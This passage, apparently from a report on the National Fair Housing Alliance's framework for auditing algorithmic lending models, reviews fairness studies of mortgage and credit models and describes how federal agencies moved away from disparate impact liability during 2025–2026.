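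The 13% is an increase in the AIR for Black applicants. If the AIR started at 0.80, a 13% increase would raise it to 0.90, about halfway to parity. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *New Report Outlines Method for Improving Mortgage Fairness* (2024), Saleh instead describes a 5–13% increase in approval rates for Black and Hispanic homebuyers, which would be about right if white approval rates barely changed. The approvals were simulated, however, because the data contained only loans that lenders had made. Merrill and colleagues treated the lowest-scoring sixth of these loans as denials.

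The 20% figure is described less accurately. Merrill and colleagues measured the standardized mean difference, the gap between two groups' average interest rates divided by the standard deviation of rates. In one place they report that it could fall by "upwards of 20 percent", and in another by about 15% or more. Suppose white borrowers pay 6.0% on average, Black borrowers pay 6.5%, and the standard deviation is one percentage point. Cutting the difference by 20% would lower the Black average to 6.4%, if nothing else changed. On a $200,000 loan, that would save about $200 of the first year's $13,000 in interest, whereas a 20% cut in borrowing costs would save $2,600.

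The claim that accuracy did not suffer also needs care. Merrill and colleagues say they rounded AUC to the nearest 0.05 when choosing models, so AUCs of 0.78 and 0.82 would count as equal. Rounding that coarse could hide a bigger loss than the one between models A and C. Elsewhere they describe a stricter margin of 0.01. They call their findings preliminary and recommend repeating the study with data on declined applicants.

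Most searches are "vertical": they adjust one type of model. Samad and colleagues propose a quicker "horizontal" search, which compares different types before anyone spends much time on one of them. They tried five types on 2021 federal mortgage data. The table shows the gaps they found between white and Black applicants, where zero means parity.

| Model type | Equal opportunity | False positive balance | Predictive parity |
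|---|---|---|---|
| K-nearest neighbors | 5% | 4% | 19% |
| Logistic regression | 6% | 10% | 18% |
| Decision tree | 11% | 17% | 14% |
| Naive Bayes | 14% | 5% | 18% |
| Random forest | 24% | 43% | 3% |

Equal opportunity concerns whether creditworthy applicants have the same chance of approval, and false positive balance whether applicants who aren't creditworthy have the same chance of denial. Predictive parity concerns whether predictions of repayment are equally reliable for both groups. The random forest, which averages many decision trees, does worst on the first two measures and best on the third. (Samad and colleagues also report "equal odds," which by their formula should average the first two columns. For the random forest that would be 33.5%, but they give 24%.)

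The random forest was the most accurate model type, with a median accuracy above 67%. Samad and colleagues also simulated a lender with $1 billion to lend. A random forest without race as an input produced the highest expected loan value but denied more Black applicants. Naive Bayes with race as an input denied the fewest, but a lender could not legally use race that way.

The study's biggest weakness is its label, because the federal data show whether a lender approved an application, not whether the borrower repaid. Samad and colleagues therefore assume that every approved loan was repaid and every rejected applicant would have defaulted. Their models learn to imitate past lending decisions, which is the kind of error that PPM's Purpose stage should catch. They also judge harm in the simulation by the share of Black applicants denied, without comparing it with the share of white applicants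 denied. Checking several types of model early is still sensible and inexpensive, but a lender can't use these results to decide which type to choose.

### When to stop searching

A lender could keep training models indefinitely in search of a less discriminatory one, and the law doesn't say how much that search should cost. HUD's statements about the cost of adopting an alternative have differed. In 2020 it stressed that a business need not accept "materially greater costs," but in 2023 it wrote that some added cost would not by itself rule out an alternative.

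Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, first released in December 2025, offer a stopping rule. It relies on the randomness of training. Running the same procedure again, with a different random split of the data for example, can produce a model that is about as accurate but has a different approval gap. The lender decides in advance how small an expected improvement would no longer justify training another model. After each new model, it calculates an upper limit on the expected improvement from one more:

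Limit = u · [1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))]

Here u is the smallest approval gap so far, t is the number of models trained, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. The part in brackets is an upper limit on the probability that the next model will beat the best one so far. Multiplying by u assumes the most favorable case, in which a better model would eliminate the gap.

Suppose the lender's best model has a gap of 10 percentage points, like model B, and δ is 5%. The expected improvement from one more model is at most 0.74 points after 100 models and at most 0.10 points after 1,000. A lender that had decided to stop at 0.10 points could show an auditor this calculation as evidence of a serious search.

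In practice, the improvements usually become negligible much sooner. Hays and colleagues tested three model types on public data about income, employment and mortgages. Approval gaps often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each new one improved the result by only hundredths of a percent on average. They trained on samples of 3,000 records, whereas lenders may have millions, and they caution that models trained on more data would probably vary less.

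The rule covers only repeated runs of a procedure the lender fixed in advance, so it can't show that the lender found the *least* discriminatory model.

### When an approval gap misleads

A low AIR doesn't prove that a lender treated anyone unfairly, because the ratio doesn't account for differences in risk. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading the ratio could be, using an audit of 79,251 personal loans that a large US online lending platform made in 2019. The audit used the same variables as the platform's own model.

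The test compares a lender's returns on loans to different groups, which should be similar if the lender prices risk accurately. If it earns less from one group, it has probably charged that group too little for its risk. The platform earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. Black borrowers and men therefore seem to have received relatively favorable prices. The platform hadn't planned this, since its target returns for both groups were among the highest.

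Coots and colleagues trace the difference to poor calibration. A model is well calibrated for a group if its members default about as often as the model predicts, so that about 10% of those assigned a 10% risk default. The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers built their own model that didn't use race or sex. It underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of women. The platform's interest rates fit the same pattern, because Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers who paid the same rate.

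Adding race and sex to the model corrected the calibration, but it would also have lowered the approval rate for Black applicants by about 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. Lenders can't legally use race or sex this way, but the result shows a problem with relying on the AIR. A lender might see a low ratio and change its model to approve more Black applicants, even though the model was already underestimating their risk.

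Defenders of disparate impact testing have several good answers. The AIR is only the first step in the legal test, and the lender can still justify a disparity by showing that it reflects creditworthiness. The audit also examined prices, not denials, and Coots and colleagues acknowledge that their test would not detect a problem if a lender turned away minority applicants at random but priced its remaining loans fairly. They studied one lender and had to estimate borrowers' race using BISG, though they expect similar patterns elsewhere because other research has found the same errors in credit scores.

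In the audit by Coots and colleagues, a model that was not given borrowers' sex overestimated women's risk, and women paid more than they should have. Coots and colleagues say that such disparities could amount to illegal disparate impact. This finding is the best reason to improve the test rather than give up testing. In another version of the paper, *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues point out that a regulator could run their test with only repayment records and borrowers' demographics.

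An auditor using PPM could ask for calibration by group as well as the AIR. AUC can't replace calibration because it measures only how well a model ranks people. The model with race and sex had an AUC of 0.667, and the model without them had an AUC of 0.665. They would count as equally good even under a 1% tolerance, despite the 3-point difference in approvals for Black applicants.

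## How regulators, lenders and researchers responded

PPM drew favorable attention when it appeared. But nearly all of its documented use is by NFHA and its partners, and NFHA has not named a regulator that requires it. Since 2025, federal agencies have been abandoning disparate impact, the legal standard behind the framework's search for less discriminatory models.

### Attention and endorsement

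The trade publication National Mortgage News covered the launch in *A.I. decisioning audit structure launched by housing group*, which relied mostly on NFHA's own description but added a statement from VantageScore, one of two companies whose credit scoring models lenders use. VantageScore said it supported initiatives like PPM but did not promise to submit its own models to an audit. Its chief executive, Silvio Tavares, urged the industry to move away from "certain scoring models" that ignored underserved borrowers. VantageScore was trying at the time to get its scores approved for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so it stood to gain if lenders dropped older scores.

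The public briefing in March 2022 is also weaker evidence of outside support than it looks. NFHA's *Virtual Briefing* (2022) lists three speakers from outside the organization. Two, Kareem Saleh and John Merrill of FairPlay, had published a policy paper with Akinwumi and Rice less than four months earlier. The third, Alex Engler, argued in his slides for the independence and access that PPM doesn't require.

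NFHA's *Tech Equity Initiative Impact Statement* (2022) reports on one page that 568 people had accessed PPM by late 2022, and on another that the PPM webpage had received just over 568 visits, which could mean far fewer people. NFHA also counted more than 300 downloads and 265 attendees at two webinars. It called this interest "unprecedented," but it reported 6,560 views for its policy paper with FairPlay, over eleven times as many. The two documents had similar numbers of downloads, so PPM may have had a small but serious readership.

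### Who has used it

In the same statement, NFHA reports that Ohio's state government was using PPM to check that the systems it owned, developed or operated were responsible. NFHA's *National Fair Housing Alliance*, a profile that seems to date from 2023, names the Urban Institute, a Washington research organization, as another user. NFHA doesn't name an Ohio agency, official or system, and it cites no confirmation from the state or the institute. "Using" PPM could mean auditing a benefits system with it or only circulating the ten-page document among staff.

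NFHA has been imprecise about similar claims elsewhere. It writes in one part of the impact statement that over 300 "organizations" had used its 2021 comment letter on AI in finance, and in another that over 300 "agencies" had used the letter to write policies. The Ohio and Urban Institute claims may well be true, but NFHA is making them about a framework it published.

The evidence that NFHA itself used PPM is better. By late 2022 it had audited an automated valuation model, software that estimates a home's value, and was auditing a model that infers people's age and gender from images. It did not report who owned either model or what the completed audit found. The mortgage study by Merrill and colleagues is the other documented case. NFHA expected a variety of third-party audits to follow but has not identified any.

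The strongest evidence on legal adoption is NFHA's *Request for Information on AI Risks and Modernization in Financial Services* (2026), a letter in which it urges Congress and regulators to use PPM. The letter cites no rule, guidance document or examination manual that already uses the framework, though NFHA had good reason to mention one. It also doesn't mention Ohio, the Urban Institute or any lender as a user. Freddie Mac's required AI audits are based on other standards.

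### NFHA's appeals to government

NFHA began pressing for tougher supervision of algorithms within weeks of publishing the framework. It sent its *Request for Input regarding the Draft Strategic Plan for Fiscal Years 2022-2026* (2022) that March to the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which oversees Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Home Loan Banks. NFHA praised the agency's AI guidance for taking account of fair lending risk, and asked for more specific examination procedures for disparate impact, including in AI systems. Such procedures would have been a natural place for PPM's questions, because a company can ignore a voluntary framework but not an examiner.

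NFHA called for independent audits in comments to FHFA that October and to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in October 2025. It made the case for PPM most directly on August 14, 2026, in the letter mentioned above, which was a response to a request for information from Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee. Democrats were then in the minority, so Waters could not move a bill through the committee on her own.

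In the letter, NFHA proposes PPM as the basis for controls before and after a model goes into use. NFHA would require the selected model to be the "least discriminatory alternative," the stricter of the framework's two wordings, and drops the phrase "any information showing," which had softened the requirement. Congress would be unwise to enact a standard that no lender can prove it has met.

The letter corrects one omission in the framework by calling independent, third-party audits "essential" in housing and finance. But NFHA still doesn't define independence or say what audit result would cause a model to fail. Those gaps would matter more in a law than in voluntary guidance, because a lender could comply by hiring a lenient auditor.

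NFHA also proposed listing the variables each model uses, and either publishing the list or keeping it for inspectors. This would be much easier to enact than its other proposals. Anyone who saw the list could object to a questionable variable. But the list would not reveal a proxy that a model builds by combining several seemingly neutral variables, so it could supplement an audit, not replace one.

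### Federal agencies abandon disparate impact

By the time NFHA wrote to Waters, the federal government had largely turned against disparate impact, the standard NFHA wanted auditors to apply. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible." The order required every agency to review its rules in light of that policy. In September, HUD said it would prioritize claims of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

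On January 14, 2026, HUD proposed deleting its disparate impact rules, including the three-step test, and leaving the subject to the courts. Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that HUD had sent the White House budget office a draft *final* rule the previous August. HUD may therefore have hoped at first to skip a new round of comments. It allowed 30 days for comment on the proposal, half its usual minimum.

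HUD argued that its rules no longer reflected current case law. It also cited *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court held that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of a statute. HUD reasoned that its own interpretation of the Fair Housing Act therefore added little. A district court had upheld HUD's rule in 2023, and an appeal was pending when HUD proposed the deletion. Law firm bloggers at Consumer Finance Monitor, who write for the lending industry, had argued that another court might still find the rule inconsistent with *Inclusive Communities*.

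HUD's argument about deference is reasonable, but its objections to the substance of the rules are poor. It wrote that its rules created "a presumption of unlawful discrimination when any variance in outcomes exists." The three-step test creates no such presumption, because a disparity alone is not enough to win a case. HUD also asserted that deleting the rules would not affect anyone's rights or obligations. Those under the statute would stay the same, but lenders would no longer have a single published account of who must prove what, and would have to work it out from court decisions that may conflict.

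In *Comments on HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026), NFHA and its allies urged HUD not to finalize the proposal. NFHA later told Waters that the change would make algorithmic bias harder to address. In April, HUD also withdrew its guidance on how the Fair Housing Act applies to digital advertising, one of the six uses that PPM covers.

FHFA published the repeal of its fair lending rule on February 6, 2026. The rule had required Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Home Loan Banks to certify that they complied with fair housing and fair lending law. According to Cooley's *FHFA Repeals Fair Housing and Fair Lending Rule*, the agency considered the rule unnecessary because these companies already have a statutory duty to promote credit in underserved markets, and it expected the repeal to save money.

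A company can lend more in underserved markets and still discriminate among applicants there. NFHA points out that the rule and related orders had also required regular reports and set out what examiners expected. In September 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that FHFA give Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac written directions on fair lending. FHFA neither agreed nor disagreed, and the recommendation was still open in August 2026.

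The CFPB's final rule, published on April 22, 2026, removed disparate impact from Regulation B because the agency reads the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as banning only intentional discrimination. Regulation B's effects test was easier to remove than HUD's because the Supreme Court's ruling in *Inclusive Communities* concerned only the Fair Housing Act.

NFHA sued the CFPB in May. On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed a second suit in federal court in Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes the plaintiffs' objections to two other parts of the rule. One narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, which had stopped lenders from avoiding Black communities when they marketed loans or opened branches. The other prohibits some lending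 programs designed to reduce documented racial disparities.

The argument HUD drew from *Loper Bright* could help these plaintiffs, because a judge does not have to defer to the CFPB's new reading of the credit statute either. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the litigation as ongoing in late October, and there was no sign of a ruling in NFHA's case.

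On August 7, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that it would stop pursuing disparate impact claims under the credit statute. According to NFHA, the FTC did so without inviting public comment and also stopped treating discrimination as a violation of the general consumer protection law it enforces.

Three days later, HUD extended its January proposal to cover its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by recipients of federal money. The Justice Department had removed disparate impact from its own Title VI rules in December 2025. HUD relied mainly on *Alexander v. Sandoval*, a 2001 Supreme Court decision that described Title VI as prohibiting only intentional discrimination. That reasoning doesn't apply to the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims. The comment period closed on October 9,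 and HUD had not finalized either proposal by early December.

HUD's constitutional argument is broader and more threatening to PPM. HUD contends that disparate impact liability pressures organizations to investigate outcomes by race and then adjust them, which it calls "racial balancing." Suppose a lender compares Black and white applicants' approval rates under two underwriting models, neither of which uses race, and picks the model with the smaller gap. By HUD's reasoning, the comparison pushes the lender toward a decision based on race, but an auditor using PPM would count it as evidence that the lender had searched properly for alternatives.

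NFHA's side has the stronger argument in this example, because the chosen model would apply the same formula and cutoff to every applicant. HUD's objection is more persuasive when a lender keeps adjusting a model until approval rates match, regardless of the applicants' risk. Many lenders worried about this kind of liability before the policy changed, and a federal agency has now given them an official argument for doing less.

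### What the agencies cannot repeal

An agency can repeal its own rules and stop bringing cases, but it can't amend a statute. The table shows the legal status of disparate impact in early December 2026.

| Law | Basis for disparate impact claims | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Housing Act | The statute, as the Supreme Court read it in 2015, and HUD's rule | HUD has proposed deleting its rule, but the Supreme Court's decision stands |
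| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Regulation B's effects test, removed in April | Two lawsuits challenge the removal |
| Title VI | Agency rules | The Justice Department has removed its provisions, and HUD has proposed the same |
| State civil rights laws | State statutes and court decisions | Federal repeals don't change them, but the FTC has proposed overriding some AI laws |

A mortgage lender therefore still has a legal reason to test its model for disparate impact, even if HUD finalizes its proposal. A company that makes only car loans has much less reason under federal law unless the plaintiffs suing the CFPB win.

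Private parties can sue under both the housing and credit statutes, but a lawsuit is a poor substitute for a regulatory examination. Rejected applicants see only their own decision, not the approval rates for each group, so they may never suspect that the model discriminates. NFHA acknowledges this problem and wants Congress to protect funding for fair housing organizations that investigate on consumers' behalf. NFHA and its members do this work, so they have a direct financial interest in that funding.

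In July 2026, NFHA and two Pennsylvania groups announced that they had settled their May 2024 complaint against Tenant Turner, a rental software company, over limits on applicants who pay with housing vouchers. A limit on vouchers is much easier to discover than a disparity produced by hundreds of variables in a credit model. Black and colleagues found that routine examinations were the main reason lenders tested at all. Without those examinations, many such disparities would probably go unnoticed.

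State enforcement may fill part of the gap. In September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states issued guidance stating that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress. They said that disparate impact protections remain enforceable and that businesses and public bodies are responsible for making sure their practices are fair. To that end, they suggested data collection and training, which PPM also covers. NFHA welcomed the guidance in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026). However, the guidance explains existing law and creates no new obligations, so it doesn't require anyone to conduct an audit. Ohio, the only state that NFHA has named as a user of PPM, did not sign it.

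In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, under which federal law would override state laws meant to prevent AI bias. NFHA objected that the FTC had used unreliable data and had not shown that such laws lead to deception. It also noted that state fair lending laws had coexisted with the FTC's statute for decades. If the FTC's position prevailed, a lender might argue that a state could not require it to use a fairer model that was even slightly less accurate.
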